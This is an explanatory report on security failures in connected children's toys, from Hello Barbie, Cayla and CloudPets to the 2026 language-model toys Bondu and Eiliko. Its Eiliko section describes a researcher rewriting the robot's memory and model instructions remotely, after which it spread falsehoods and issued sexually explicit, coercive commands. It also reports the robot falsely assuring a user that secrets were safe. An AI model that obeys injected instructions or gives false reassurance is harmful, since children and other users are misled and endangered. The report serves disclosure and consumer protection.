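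Munro had welcomed the button as a "push-to-talk device". A six-year-old could use it without a password or technical knowledge. A tool-using agent that asks its owner to confirm a payment relies on the same principle, although the confirmation usually depends on software. But the button could not protect anything a child had already said. Those recordings were on ToyTalk's servers, and most of the flaws researchers found were there or in the app.

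### What researchers found in Hello Barbie

The first alarm about Hello Barbie was partly false. In November 2015 the security researcher Matt Jakubowski told NBC Chicago that he had extracted Wi-Fi network names, account identifiers and audio files from one of the dolls. He thought it "just a matter of time" before someone could make the doll say anything they liked. Early coverage went further, and ITPro's *Parents should be wary of all connected toys, expert says* reported that an attacker could listen in through the microphone.

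ToyTalk answered that Jakubowski had needed to take a doll apart and had obtained no passwords or recordings of children. Jakubowski then corrected the story in an update to Global News' *Security experts allege Hello Barbie can be hacked*, explaining that the audio files were stock lines for when the doll could not reach the internet. He said ToyTalk had done an "outstanding job" on security but repeated that a sophisticated attacker might still find a way in.

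Bluebox Security, a San Francisco firm, and the independent researcher Andrew Hay found more serious problems. Three of them stand out:

- **The app.** It used a built-in password when proving to ToyTalk's servers that it was genuine, and this password was the same in every copy. According to the Daily Herald's *Hello (hackable) Barbie*, an attacker who discovered it could have made a fraudulent app that might steal recordings. Genesis had made much the same mistake with Cayla's database key.
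- **Setup.** While a family was setting up the doll, a nearby attacker could have imitated the Wi-Fi network it expected and intercepted the data.
- **The servers.** They accepted an outdated form of encryption, and were therefore open to POODLE, a widely publicised attack that forces a connection to fall back on weak protection.

Andrew Blaich of Bluebox told Motherboard that the POODLE flaw could have let someone steal the conversations a doll uploaded (*Bugs in 'Hello Barbie' Could Have Let Hackers Spy on Children's Chats*). ToyTalk's co-founder, Martin Reddy, later wrote that Hello Barbie had never used the affected servers. The accounts conflict, and ToyTalk was in a better position to know but also had more reason to play the problem down. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would first have had to get onto the connection between the doll and the server.

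The Hello Barbie disclosure went well. eWeek's *Hello Barbie Toy Security Issues Disclosed and Fixed Quickly* (2015) reports that Bluebox contacted ToyTalk in mid-November, got a reply within hours and saw the first fixes the same day. Bluebox waited until 4 December to publish. During the same weeks, VTech's staff were redirecting a journalist who wanted to report a stolen database, and Genesis still had not secured Cayla's pairing ten months after Munro's demonstration.

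ToyTalk also started a bug bounty programme, which offered outsiders $100 to $10,000 for reporting flaws. Mattel said only that it was working closely with ToyTalk.

The second part of Somerset Recon's *Hello Barbie Security*, published in January 2016, had the longest list of flaws. The firm found 14 and rated ten as low risk and four as medium. Only two, both minor, concerned the doll. Most of the others were in ToyTalk's websites and online services, which Munro had warned about a year earlier.

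Somerset Recon considered the worst flaw to be in the parents' login, where an attacker could find out which usernames existed and then guess passwords without ever locking the account. ToyTalk disputed this, telling Motherboard for *More Security Vulnerabilities Found in Hello Barbie Toy's Servers* that its system allowed only about 12 attempts a minute, after which even a correct guess looked like a failure. That would slow an attacker considerably, but a patient one could still try thousands of common passwords a day. A successful guess would have given access to a child's recordings without anyone touching the doll.

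Somerset Recon found so many flaws so quickly that it believed ToyTalk had done little or no security analysis before the launch and was using the bounty as a cheap alternative. ToyTalk replied that an outside company had audited the system before the launch and in the weeks after, and that the audit and the bounty had already revealed the issues Somerset Recon raised.

These accounts can be reconciled. There may well have been an audit, but part of it took place after families had bought the doll, and by January seven of the 14 flaws were still open. The bounty worked in that researchers reported problems and ToyTalk fixed them. But as Somerset Recon argued, it left customers' information at risk while researchers and criminals raced to find the flaws.

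### The complaints of December 2016

The Norwegian Consumer Council complained to Norway's data protection authority and consumer ombudsman about Cayla and i-Que, but not about Hello Barbie, which was not on sale in Norway. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wrote to the European Commission and other authorities. In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups complained to the FTC, alleging violations of COPPA.

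Communications of the ACM quotes Finn Myrstad, who headed the Council's digital work, as saying that the company had known of the problem since January 2015 and was still selling the doll for Christmas 2016 "with no improvement on the security". Myrstad also asked whom a parent should hold responsible when one company makes the toy, another the app and a third the speech recognition. The magazine asked all four companies named in the complaints for comment, and none replied.

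The Council objected that the privacy policy of Nuance, the speech-recognition company, let it use data for almost any purpose and told people under 18 not to send it any information, although Nuance was processing the speech of small children. Nuance also sold voice identification to military, intelligence and police customers. The company replied on its blog that it did not use or sell voice data for marketing or advertising, and did not share one customer's voice data with another.

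Genesis's terms also differed from its practice. The terms allowed targeted advertising based on personal information, but Genesis did not seem to receive any data in Bouvet's tests. This is better for the children than the terms suggest, though a company that does not collect data has no obvious reason to reserve the right to advertise with it.

Hello Barbie's terms were better on advertising because they ruled out using children's data for it. But they let ToyTalk share written transcripts of children's conversations with other companies for unrelated research, and keep recordings for its own research after removing them from the parent's account. The Council criticised both provisions. Neither the button nor encryption would have protected children's data from these uses.

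The Council also pointed out that the European Toy Safety Directive covered physical, flammable, chemical, electrical, hygiene and radioactive hazards but not digital security. A doll could therefore comply with it and still accept a connection from any phone in range.

### The German ban

On 17 February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), Germany's federal network regulator, announced that it had banned Cayla under a law about spying devices and had already taken some products off the market with the cooperation of distributors. The action followed legal concerns raised by Stefan Hessel, a student at Saarland University, according to *My Friend Cayla doll*, a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

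The legal ground was section 90 of the Telecommunications Act, which applies to an object that passes for something else or is disguised as an everyday item. The disguise or the way the object works must also make it particularly suitable for listening to private speech, or taking pictures of people, without their noticing. A doll with a hidden microphone and a radio transmitter fits this description fairly easily.

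The German regulator objected to more than Cayla's insecure pairing. Its first concern was that the doll could record and transmit conversations without the parents' knowledge. It added that a company could use such a toy to advertise to children, and that anyone nearby could listen in if the manufacturer had not protected the wireless connection. A passkey would have addressed only the last concern, so by the regulator's reasoning, a Cayla with secure pairing might still have been illegal in Germany.

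It is less clear how Hello Barbie would have fared, and the question did not arise because Mattel had not released it there. It also had a hidden microphone and a transmitter, but the microphone worked only while a child held down a button, which hardly made the doll "particularly suitable" for secret listening.

The ban was a blunt remedy for families who already owned the doll. The regulator did not ask shops for buyers' names and planned no proceedings against parents, trusting them to make sure the doll posed no risk. It left any criminal cases to prosecutors. BEUC's *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* (2017) welcomed the decision and urged other countries to follow, but objected that parents were being asked to destroy a toy they had paid for and would struggle to get compensation.

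Vivid's German company said it would challenge the ban in court. It insisted that Cayla was "not an espionage device" and was safe for anyone who followed the user manual. Munro (2017), in *No Genesis Toys, My Friend Cayla can be hacked*, tested this defence by buying a new doll on eBay, which arrived in German-market packaging. The relevant advice in the manual was to switch Cayla off after use to save the battery.

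Following the tip would not have kept a family safe. Munro filmed Cayla telling a child a story. The child then wandered off with the phone, and once it was out of range, another device connected and played offensive songs through the doll. Another device could also have connected if the phone's battery had died. The child had not finished playing in either case, so there was no reason to switch the doll off. Vivid was also making small children responsible for a check that the toy should have performed itself.

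Neither Bouvet nor the Bundesnetzagentur cited a case of a stranger using Cayla to listen or talk to a child. Such an incident would be hard to detect, though, because the doll kept no visible record of which phones had connected to it.

### France's formal notice

French regulators used data protection law, which fit the fault more closely. According to Privacy International's *French DPA demands security fixes to connected toys*, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, acted on a consumer association's findings, inspecting the toys online in January and November 2017 and sending a questionnaire to the company's Hong Kong headquarters.

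On 20 November the CNIL issued a formal notice to Genesis Industries Limited, and it made the notice public on 4 December, according to the law firm CMS. It gave the company two months to comply. The CNIL identified two breaches. The toys failed to respect people's privacy, because a stranger could connect unnoticed and hear family conversations, and Genesis had not properly informed the people whose data it was processing.

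The CNIL closed the case on 20 July 2018 without announcing a fine. The IAPP's *CNIL closes formal notice against IoT toy company* reports that Genesis had dealt with several of the issues and that, after further checks, the authority concluded the toys no longer processed data covered by the French Act. This ended the company's obligations under that law, but it did not necessarily make the dolls already in children's bedrooms safer, because a stranger's phone could connect to Cayla directly, without the app or Genesis's servers.

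## CloudPets, 2016–2018: an open database, unanswered warnings and an unprotected toy

VTech lost customer data through a website, and My Friend Cayla let strangers connect over Bluetooth. CloudPets, a range of stuffed animals from the Californian company Spiral Toys, had both kinds of fault. Outsiders began reporting them in October 2016, but the company did not publicly acknowledge any problem until late February 2017.

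Parents used a phone app to exchange voice messages with their child, who recorded and heard them on the toy. Relatives whom the parent had approved could join in from anywhere. The toy had no internet connection of its own, so it exchanged messages with the phone over Bluetooth Low Energy, and the app relayed them over the internet. Spiral Toys kept every message as an audio file in storage it rented from Amazon. Hunt doubted that the average parent realised this.

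### Christmas Day to 13 January

In *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed*, Hunt reconstructed what happened with help from Niall Merrigan, who was cataloguing exposed databases at the time. Merrigan used historical records from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices and servers, which showed that anyone could read two CloudPets databases without logging in on 25 December 2016. The records went back no further, so the databases may have been open for longer.

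The databases' names marked them as copies for testing and for staging, the final check before new software goes live. They held real families' details, although such copies should contain invented data. Screenshots sent to Motherboard showed 821,296 user records and references to 2,182,337 voice recordings. Motherboard also published a figure of 821,396 users from Victor Gevers, chairman of the GDI Foundation, a non-profit that reports security flaws to the organisations affected. One of the two user counts probably contains a typing error.

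Hunt counted four attempts to warn the company:

- On 30 December the person who had sent Motherboard the screenshots, evidently Gevers, wrote that the database was open to outside connections.
- On 31 December a second person, who moved in circles that trade stolen data, wrote to the support address on the CloudPets website. The message bounced.
- The same person then tried the contact listed in the public registration record for the company's web domain, which seems to have been a marketing firm called On Demand.
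- On 4 January that person wrote to Linode, the company that hosted the server.

Nobody replied to any of the warnings. Only Gevers's is known to have reached one of Spiral Toys' own systems. Threatpost reports that Gevers filed a ticket in the company's customer support software on 31 December and received an automatic acknowledgement.

Criminals found the databases too. In early January several groups were searching the internet for open databases that ran on MongoDB, a widely used database program. They deleted the data and left a note demanding payment for its return. By 7 January the two CloudPets databases were gone, and a new one had replaced them, with a name Merrigan had seen in other ransom cases. Two more appeared on 8 January. Shodan does not record what such databases contain, so Hunt inferred the three ransom demands from the names. The inference seems safe because the same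 names were appearing on many other servers at the time.

By 13 January, searches on Shodan found no open CloudPets database. Gevers dated the deletion to 12 January, but Spiral Toys later said it had fixed the fault on 9 January. Either way, the databases had been open for at least two weeks, and other people had already copied them.

In February the second person sent Hunt 583,503 of the records. Hunt was teaching a security workshop that week, and one of the students, Jason Pagel, had a CloudPets account. Pagel's record dated from Christmas Day, when his six-year-old daughter got the toy. Pagel told Hunt his old password, and it matched the hash in the file.

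Hunt then took the story to Franceschi-Bicchierai, the journalist who had broken the VTech story, hoping a reporter would get an answer where researchers had not. The phone numbers the reporter tried were dead or rang unanswered, and the company did not reply to the emails he sent to its public addresses. Both men published on 27 February.

### The database, the recordings and the passwords

The databases required no login, which was the simplest fault and exposed the most information. They held email addresses, hashed passwords, children's names, the day and month of their birth, and the relatives and friends who could send each child messages.

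The recordings were separate files in Amazon's storage service, and the databases held a link to each one. Hunt opened an account, uploaded a photo and left a voice message, and found that anyone with the link to either file could open it without logging in.

Gevers described the file names as randomly generated, which could have given some protection by making the links hard to guess. But whoever copied the databases already had the links to more than two million recordings. Closing the databases in January did not solve this problem. When Hunt made the test in February, the files were still available to anyone with a link.

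Attackers could also get in by guessing passwords. Spiral Toys had stored them much better than VTech had, using bcrypt, a deliberately slow hashing procedure that limits a thief to a few guesses a second on each processor. But the company set no rules for passwords, so a single letter was enough, and its own tutorial video showed someone choosing three neighbouring keys.

Slow hashing helps against an attacker who must try many passwords, but does little against one who tries only a few common ones. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, trying every combination of eight lower-case letters on one account would take more than 600 years. Trying five very common passwords on each of the 583,503 accounts would take about three and a half days. Hunt tried a handful of common passwords, along with the brand name and the password from the tutorial, and quickly cracked a large number. From that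 brief run, Hunt estimated that thousands of accounts used one of them. Anyone who found a password could log in through the app and play the family's messages.

Gevers pointed out that the databases linked each message to its audio file, so anyone who could change a database could point a message at a different file. If the live app relied on the exposed copy, a stranger anywhere in the world could have chosen what a child's toy played. Pagel also feared that someone might use the stolen information to send his daughter inappropriate messages. None of the researchers reported that anyone had done so.

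### What Spiral Toys denied

In an interview that appeared in TechCentral.ie's *Smart teddy bears involved in a contentious data breach* (2017), the chief executive, Mark Myers, said, "Were voice recordings stolen? Absolutely not." He called the matter "a very minimal issue" and said the headlines about two million leaked messages were completely false.

Myers had a point about the headlines, because some press reports, including Electronic Specifier's *Not so cuddly*, wrongly put the recordings inside the open database. Hunt agreed that nobody had taken recordings from the database. But Myers denied that recordings had been stolen by any route, which the company was in no position to know. Spiral Toys told the Californian authorities that "from our best efforts" it could not detect a breach of messages or images, but did not explain what it had checked.

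Hunt claimed only that the links were exposed and worked without a login, and that many accounts had passwords anyone could guess. Hunt did not say that anyone had downloaded the recordings in bulk, and stated that the number of downloads was unknown. Dissent (2017), in *Spiral Toys sends something to the California Attorney General*, made the same point and added that the company's other claims should be read sceptically because some were easy to refute. It is therefore accurate to call the 2.2 million recordings exposed, but nobody has shown how many strangers listened to them.

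Spiral Toys made several other claims in its notice to the state's attorney general on 28 February and in an FAQ for customers:

| Spiral Toys' claim | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| It first heard of a possible breach on 22 February | Gevers had an automatic acknowledgement from its support system, dated 31 December |
| The fault was on a temporary migration server, and the live service was unaffected | Hunt found that the live app contacted the same server |
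| It had cancelled all existing passwords | Hunt could still log in with an old three-letter one |
| It would notify about 500,000 users | The database held more than 820,000 user records |

The second claim is harder to judge than the others. Hunt thought one of the two exposed databases was probably in live use. But the service was working in February, a month after criminals had deleted both, so Spiral Toys or its supplier must have had another copy. That fits the company's account fairly well, though a restored backup would also explain why the service was working. The distinction made no difference to the families, because the exposed copy contained their real details.

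It's also unclear who knew what in January. Hunt thought Spiral Toys and mReady, the Romanian company whose web domain the app used, could not both have missed the ransom notes, since somebody had closed the databases. Spiral Toys said its outside developers had not detected the breach. Perhaps the supplier secured the server without telling anyone, but Myers also said the company had made security changes in January that MongoDB had asked for. So someone was working on the server's security more than six weeks before customers heard anything.

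Myers had seen the journalist Franceschi-Bicchierai's messages but ignored them, saying that "you don't respond to some random person about a data breach". Hunt replied that random people are exactly who report such breaches. California law required companies to notify residents whose data an unauthorised person had acquired, and from 1 January 2017 it also covered encrypted data. Spiral Toys began emailing customers about two months after the exposure. According to Motherboard's *Hacked Toymaker Didn’t Alert Customers to Data Breach for Two Months*, Pagel had still not received a message that Thursday.

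On 7 March, Senator Bill Nelson, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Myers more than a page of questions and asked for answers by 23 March. *Senator Seeks Answers From Toy Maker Following 'CloudPets' Teddy Bear Breach* (Blake, 2017) reported that Nelson questioned whether the company had complied with COPPA, the law under which the FTC later charged VTech.

### The unicorn

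On 28 February, the day after the database story broke, the British firm Context Information Security published its findings on the toy itself. Its researcher Paul Stone had begun examining a CloudPets unicorn for fun, to see how real products used Bluetooth Low Energy.

Like Cayla, the unicorn accepted a connection from any phone without a pairing check. Stone could send it a recording to play, and filmed it saying "Exterminate, annihilate, destroy." Stone could also silently start the toy's recorder and download the audio. An ordinary phone could do this from about 10 metres, and Electronic Specifier gives a range of 10 to 30 metres for Bluetooth Low Energy. Stone told Motherboard that a directional antenna would extend the range, so someone outside the house could reach a toy inside.

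The CloudPets unicorn was a less effective bugging device than Cayla because it stored messages, while Cayla worked as a live headset. According to Stone, the unicorn could hold only five 40-second messages, and an eavesdropper had to be within range both to start a recording and to collect it.

Stone thought an attacker might be able to remove the time limit by replacing the toy's firmware, the software built into it. Spiral Toys had not signed the firmware cryptographically, as a careful maker would, so the toy could not reject firmware from anyone else. Stone believed that anyone could overwrite it. Threatpost later described this as an attack requiring physical access to the toy, which would make it much less of a threat to most families. Playing messages through the toy was easier, and it could affect more than the child. In 2017 security researchers used a hijacked CloudPets toy to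 place an order through an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, in the same room.

Stone had been trying to reach Spiral Toys since October 2016, by email and through its Facebook and Twitter accounts. The CloudPets Twitter account had been dormant since July of that year. Until the maker fixed the toy, Context could only advise owners to keep it switched off when nobody was playing with it. That is sensible, but like Vivid's advice about Cayla, it leaves the family responsible for keeping the toy secure.

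### Why nobody fixed it

Spiral Toys was running out of money well before the exposure. Spiral Toys' *Form 10-Q* (2016), a quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists $16,254 in cash at the end of June 2016. The company's operations had used just over $1 million in the previous six months, so the cash would last about three days at that rate. Revenue for those six months was $8,810, all from digital content sold to existing toy owners, compared with about $1.5 million a year earlier. A large wholesale customer had cancelled an order, the firms that distributed CloudPets were in dispute over payment, and the company was cutting staff. Its auditors had already expressed substantial doubt that it could stay in business.

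By February 2017 the company's shares were worth less than half a cent each. Hunt valued the company at $262,000, down more than 99 per cent from its peak, and concluded that it had probably shut down. It had not entirely shut down, since Myers was giving interviews within hours, but a company in that state is unlikely to have had anyone whose job was to read security reports.

The money troubles may also explain why one of the four warnings went unanswered. In the same filing, Spiral Toys reported that a firm called OnDemand owed it $163,900 and could not pay until another company in the chain had paid OnDemand. If this was the On Demand listed as the contact for the web domain, the warning went to a business that was caught up in the payment dispute and perhaps had no reason to pass it on.

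Outsourcing made matters worse. Myers said another company managed the servers, and the app depended on a domain belonging to mReady, which did not answer Franceschi-Bicchierai either. Parents dealt only with the CloudPets brand, while the people who could close the database worked elsewhere. A year later, the FTC's order against VTech addressed this kind of arrangement by requiring the company to choose suppliers that could protect its data.

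Lack of money explains the company's later silence better than it explains the original faults, since a database login and a minimum password length cost almost nothing. Asked about the missing password rules, Myers said that "we have to find a balance" and asked, "How much is too much?", which suggests that the company left them out for convenience. Stone suspected that the Bluetooth connection was left unprotected for the same reason, having found that many makers skip pairing to keep their products simple.

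One piece of evidence suggests that someone at Spiral Toys could still reply to a report. The company had introduced the Wiggy Piggy Bank in April 2016, and that toy's maker was one of the few to answer Shasha and colleagues. If Spiral Toys still ran the product by then, it was paying attention to its newest toy while neglecting CloudPets, which children already had at home.

### The 2018 audit and the retailers

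The Bluetooth fault remained after the publicity. In November 2017, Which? found four toys open to strangers, including CloudPets, and asked for such toys to be made secure or taken off sale. Privacy International's *Consumer watchdog calls on retailers to stop selling connected toys* attributes another toy in the same test, the Toy-fi Teddy, to Spiral Toys as well. The company did not comment.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, then paid the security firm Cure53 to test CloudPets in March 2018. CBS News' *Amazon will stop selling connected toy filled with security issues* reports three main findings. Strangers could still connect over Bluetooth, more than a year after Stone's demonstration, and the toy still accepted firmware from anyone. The third problem was new. The app sent users to a CloudPets web address that the company had neglected to keep and that was now for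 sale, so a criminal could have bought it and put up a fake page for parents who trusted the app.

The auditors wrote that the company "clearly does not care" about its users' security and privacy. That may be unfair to a company that hardly existed any more. Threatpost reported that Spiral Toys had gone out of business in 2017, although Cure53 found that someone had updated the Android app as late as January 2018. The SEC also brought a proceeding against Spiral Toys and three other companies, one of them an energy firm. It led to a default decision that later became final (Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-18552), and it probably concerned the company's duties to investors rather than its toys.

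On 28 May 2018 the EFF, which had seen Mozilla's unpublished audit, wrote to Walmart, Target and Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Security Concerns Prompt Retailers To Pull CloudPets Toys* quotes the letter, in which the EFF called the case "a breach of trust" and asked Spiral Toys for security audits, a policy for handling vulnerability reports and authentication on the Bluetooth connection. Mozilla had meanwhile prepared a public petition against the three retailers but, according to Mic's *Target and Walmart stop selling the superhackable kids’ toy CloudPets* (2018), never had to release it. Target and Walmart stopped selling the toys first, and Amazon followed on 5 June, a day after Mozilla sent it the research.

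Naked Security included eBay among the retailers that had withdrawn the toys, but when Threatpost checked, eBay had promised to remove the listings and some were still up.

Retailers acted more than 15 months after Hunt and Stone published, far more slowly than Bondu, a maker of AI toys, would respond to a report in 2026. By June 2018 there was little left to withdraw. Threatpost put the total at about 20 items, and AdWeek reported that Amazon had only one, a toy unicorn. Retailers could not fix the toys that families already owned, which mattered more.

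In *Retailers*, a 2019 appeal to Amazon, Target, Walmart and Best Buy, Mozilla cited CloudPets as proof that pressure on shops works, and argued that a company whose product is dropped "will be compelled to improve" it. The case supports only the first claim. Shops responded within days once Mozilla and the EFF contacted them, which suggests that they could have done so in 2017. But Spiral Toys had failed and had no sales left to protect, so it improved nothing as a result.

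Mozilla and its allies asked the four retailers to hold every connected product to five minimum guidelines: encrypted communications, automatic security updates, strong passwords, a system for handling reported vulnerabilities, and an accessible privacy policy. The password rule would have protected many CloudPets accounts. The vulnerability guideline includes a contact for reporting flaws, which some laws later made compulsory and which would have given Gevers and Stone somewhere to write. None of the five directly requires a login on the company's database or a pairing check on the toy, so a retailer could have applied the whole list and missed CloudPets' two worst faults unless it also tested the product.

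## Bondu and Eiliko, 2026: toys built on language models

In 2026 security researchers gained access to stored conversations from two products built on language models: the stuffed toys made by Bondu, a young American company, and Eiliko, a small robot from the Chinese company Energize Lab. Such toys gather much more than Spiral Toys' products did, because the child chats with them freely and the maker keeps the conversations so that the toy can refer back to them. Spiral Toys left more than two million voice messages accessible to strangers, but parents and children had recorded those messages on purpose.

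### Why these toys keep so much

Cayla and Hello Barbie mostly spoke prewritten lines. This limited what they could talk about, but the maker could review every line before a child heard it. A language model composes each reply during the conversation. It can keep up when a child moves from dinosaurs to a quarrel at school, but nobody can review its answers in advance.

A language model does not carry anything over from one conversation to the next by itself, so software on the maker's servers has to store what the child said and add it to the model's input next time. Bondu's toy used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, and the company's servers supplied the models with a profile of the child and earlier conversations.

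A thief can therefore read the file on the child, as the intruder at VTech read the records there, but someone who can change the file can also change how the toy behaves.

A toy can remember a child without its maker keeping every transcript. The prototype in *If My Toy Could Talk* works from recent messages and a summary. With that design, a maker could delete old transcripts and the toy would still remember the name of the child's dog.

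Language models also make it easy to infer things about the speaker. VTech stored what parents typed into forms, whereas Energize Lab's service analysed conversations and recorded what they suggested about a person's character, relationships and mood.

### Bondu's staff portal

The Bondu case began when a neighbour of the security researcher Joseph Thacker pre-ordered two of the toys for her children and asked him whether they were safe. Thacker (2026) writes in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that his first impression was good. The toy was expensive, and Bondu's website had a section on safety and mentioned two certifications. Thacker asked a friend, Joel, known as teknogeek, to help. After about half an hour of work, Joel found a Bondu web portal that offered a Google login.

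Both men got in with their own Google accounts. They had expected a page for parents, but this was the portal from which Bondu's staff ran the service. It showed them:

- transcripts of children's conversations with the toy
- each child's name, birth date, likes and dislikes, and the names of family members
- the goals that parents had set for the child, and the name the child had given the toy
- each toy's battery level, whether it was awake, and a location based on its internet address

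They could also restart toys and update their firmware. Thacker does not say whether they could have installed their own firmware or only Bondu's. Installing their own might have let strangers get around the toy's other protections.

WIRED first reported the case in late January. Bondu confirmed that the portal had held more than 50,000 transcripts, according to dev.ua's *AI toy leaked 50,000 chat records with children*. They covered nearly every conversation children had had with the toy, except those deleted by hand.

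What Thacker calls an authentication bypass was closer to a failure of authorisation. Google checked who was logging in, but Bondu did not check whether that person worked for the company, so it treated anyone with a Google account as staff.

The researchers found a second authorisation fault. Bondu's servers would return any child's profile to someone who guessed the child's ID number. Hunt had found a similar fault at VTech, where a user could read another account's data.

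The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the case because an AI system powered the chats and produced the transcripts, according to *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (OECD, 2026). But neither fault had anything to do with the language model, and a website from 2015 could have had both. The model mattered because it gave Bondu a reason to collect the transcripts.

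### Ten minutes to close it

Joel emailed Bondu's support address at 4:43 on the afternoon of 10 January, a Saturday. An hour later he wrote to the chief executive on LinkedIn, and at 6:44 he sent the full report. Bondu took the portal offline at 6:54. (Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, evidently a slip, since GPT-5 did not exist then.)

By the next day the company had fixed both faults, with its lead engineer working until six in the morning. Bondu also found a few more places where its servers did not properly check who could see which records, and it began setting up a bug bounty programme. Thacker thought the company had taken the matter seriously, which seems right. By contrast, people who owned CloudPets toys had waited about two months to hear that anything was wrong.

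Still, the quick result depended partly on Joel's persistence. When he got no answer from the support address within the hour, he reached the right person through a social network. A published contact for security reports would have made this unnecessary.

Bondu checked the portal's access logs and found no unauthorised visits other than the two researchers'. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports the company's broader statement that it had no evidence of misuse by anyone else. VTech had kept too few logs to make such a statement. However, these are Bondu's own claims, and the portal's logs would not necessarily show whether somebody had used the other fault to collect profiles.

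Bondu already had some good safeguards before the researchers investigated. It automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, and its portal offered no way to listen through a toy's microphone or change what the toy said during a live conversation. A stranger could therefore read a child's past conversations but could not talk to the child through the toy, as strangers could with Cayla.

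Everyone at Bondu helped with customer support, so everyone had access to the portal. Thacker considers this a serious risk because criminals often trick or bribe support workers. Restricting the login to employees fixed the immediate fault, but under the principle of least privilege, most employees would not have access to transcripts either.

Parents had little chance of spotting any of this. Thacker believed Bondu's privacy policy disclosed the data the company collected, but doubted that most people would read it. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) found nothing about security or privacy in what Bondu told customers about safety. Bondu wrote about its "safety and behavior systems" and 18 months of testing, which concern what the toy says to a child.

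### Eiliko's 13 million conversations

Energize Lab, based in Shenzhen, became known for an earlier robot called Eilik, which has more than 300,000 users according to Notebookcheck. Its follow-up, Eiliko, starts at $59.90, connects to home Wi-Fi and holds conversations. Both adults and children use it.

The researcher Sammy Azdoufal examined Eiliko with The Verge, a technology news site, which published its investigation in mid-October 2026. In February, Lichtenberg (2026) had written in Fortune about his access to thousands of robot vacuum cleaners.

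TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots, apparently every Eiliko in active use. That is roughly 190 conversations per robot. The largest share of the data came from the United States. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children, so if each child had a separate robot, nearly half the robots were talking to a child.

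Bliźniuk (2026) writes in a Polish report, *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność*, that anyone who knew where to look could have accessed the servers. If so, this was much like CloudPets' exposed database, but with about six times as many entries.

The service's profiles included people's names, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits, along with their email and internet addresses. It described one 52-year-old customer service worker as kind and hardworking, as having trouble trusting family members, and as someone who "currently feels isolated". Bliźniuk reports that it also recorded children's complaints to the robot about loneliness or trouble at school.

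A scammer looking for lonely people would find such a file more useful than VTech's list of home addresses. The file was also easy to search. Azdoufal typed in "suicide" and got back passages in which users had asked about death.

The service also stored photographs of children, some of them unencrypted, and short audio clips at web addresses that anyone could open. A larger robot in the same family has a camera. Most of the clips TechSpot described were brief commands to the robot, but in one longer recording a baby was crying in the background.

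### What Energize Lab had promised

In its *Software Privacy Policy* (2025), EnergizeLab promised to encrypt voice recordings sent to partners such as Alibaba Cloud, which would delete them "as soon as processing is complete". It also promised not to store or transmit original photos. The stored clips and photographs are hard to reconcile with these promises.

The transcripts are a less clear case. Bliźniuk treats them as another broken promise, but the company had promised to delete the recordings, not the text it made from them. A parent would hardly notice the distinction, and the text is easier for a thief to use because a computer can search it in seconds.

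Energize Lab did not tell users in its policy that it would write descriptions of their personalities. It gave the United States and Germany as examples of where its data centres might be, but The Verge found that the service could store conversations in China. It also invited guardians to write in if it had "inadvertently collected" a child's information, although its own database contained more than 31,000 children's profiles.

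The FTC treated VTech's false assurance about encryption as deception, separately from the company's weak security. Energize Lab's statements about photos and recordings raise a similar question, although there is no public sign that a regulator has taken it up.

### The reporter's robot

The Verge relied on its own test as well as data from strangers. Its reporter, whom LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names as Sean Hollister, bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Hollister asked whether it ever told anyone else what it heard. The robot answered, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes.

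This test ruled out the innocent explanations that the data was an old backup or a set of invented test records, both of which had confused the CloudPets story. A new customer's words had gone straight into a data store that an outsider could read.

The robot's promise was false. The model had no information about who had access to the servers, but it produced a friendly sentence anyway. Cayla's makers could have removed such a line from the list of stock answers.

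Azdoufal then remotely changed the robot's memory and the instructions that the service sent to its language model. The robot began to call Hollister "Martha" and said that Hollister's parents had died in a car accident. It also insisted that the Earth was flat. When Hollister objected that a teacher had taught otherwise, it replied, "Your teacher is wrong, the Earth is flat, I verified it myself".

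Some safeguards still worked. The robot warned against getting into a stranger's car. When asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic, which is weak but not false.

In a later test, Azdoufal asked Hollister to reconnect the robot to the internet, and the robot then issued sexually explicit, coercive commands. The earlier refusals probably came from the model's training, or from instructions that Azdoufal had not yet changed. Either way, a family could not have relied on them once an outsider could edit the model's input.

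### Nobody answered

Azdoufal and the journalists tried more than ten email addresses at Energize Lab and messaged employees on LinkedIn, which had worked with Bondu. According to Bliźniuk, they got no reply.

Researchers normally wait to disclose a flaw until the maker has had time to fix it. In this case the maker would not talk, so The Verge had to choose between warning owners and staying silent about a flaw that other people might find. It published about two months after Hollister bought the robot. As of early December 2026 there was no public word of a fix, and owners should assume that the flaw remains.

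An owner can disconnect the robot from Wi-Fi, which presumably puts it out of an attacker's reach, since Azdoufal needed Hollister's robot back online for the later test. Disconnecting it does not remove the conversations already on the servers, and owners who want those removed have to ask the company that ignored the warnings.

### A rewritten memory compared with a stranger's voice

What Azdoufal did to Eiliko was voice injection, as speaking through Cayla was, but in a more powerful form.

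| | Speaking through Cayla | Swapping a CloudPets message, as Gevers feared | Rewriting Eiliko's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker has to be | Within Bluetooth range | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| How long it lasts | Until the phone disconnects | Until someone removes the message | Until someone restores the memory |
| How many toys at once | One per phone | Possibly all, if the live app used the exposed database | All of them, according to Azdoufal |
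| Whether the toy can answer the child | Yes, while the attacker talks | No | Yes, without the attacker |

The last row may matter most. A stranger speaking through Cayla had to keep talking, and a child or parent might notice that the voice was wrong. Eiliko had false information in its memory, and the model made up arguments to defend it, which the robot spoke in its usual voice. Azdoufal did not have to be listening when Hollister mentioned a teacher.

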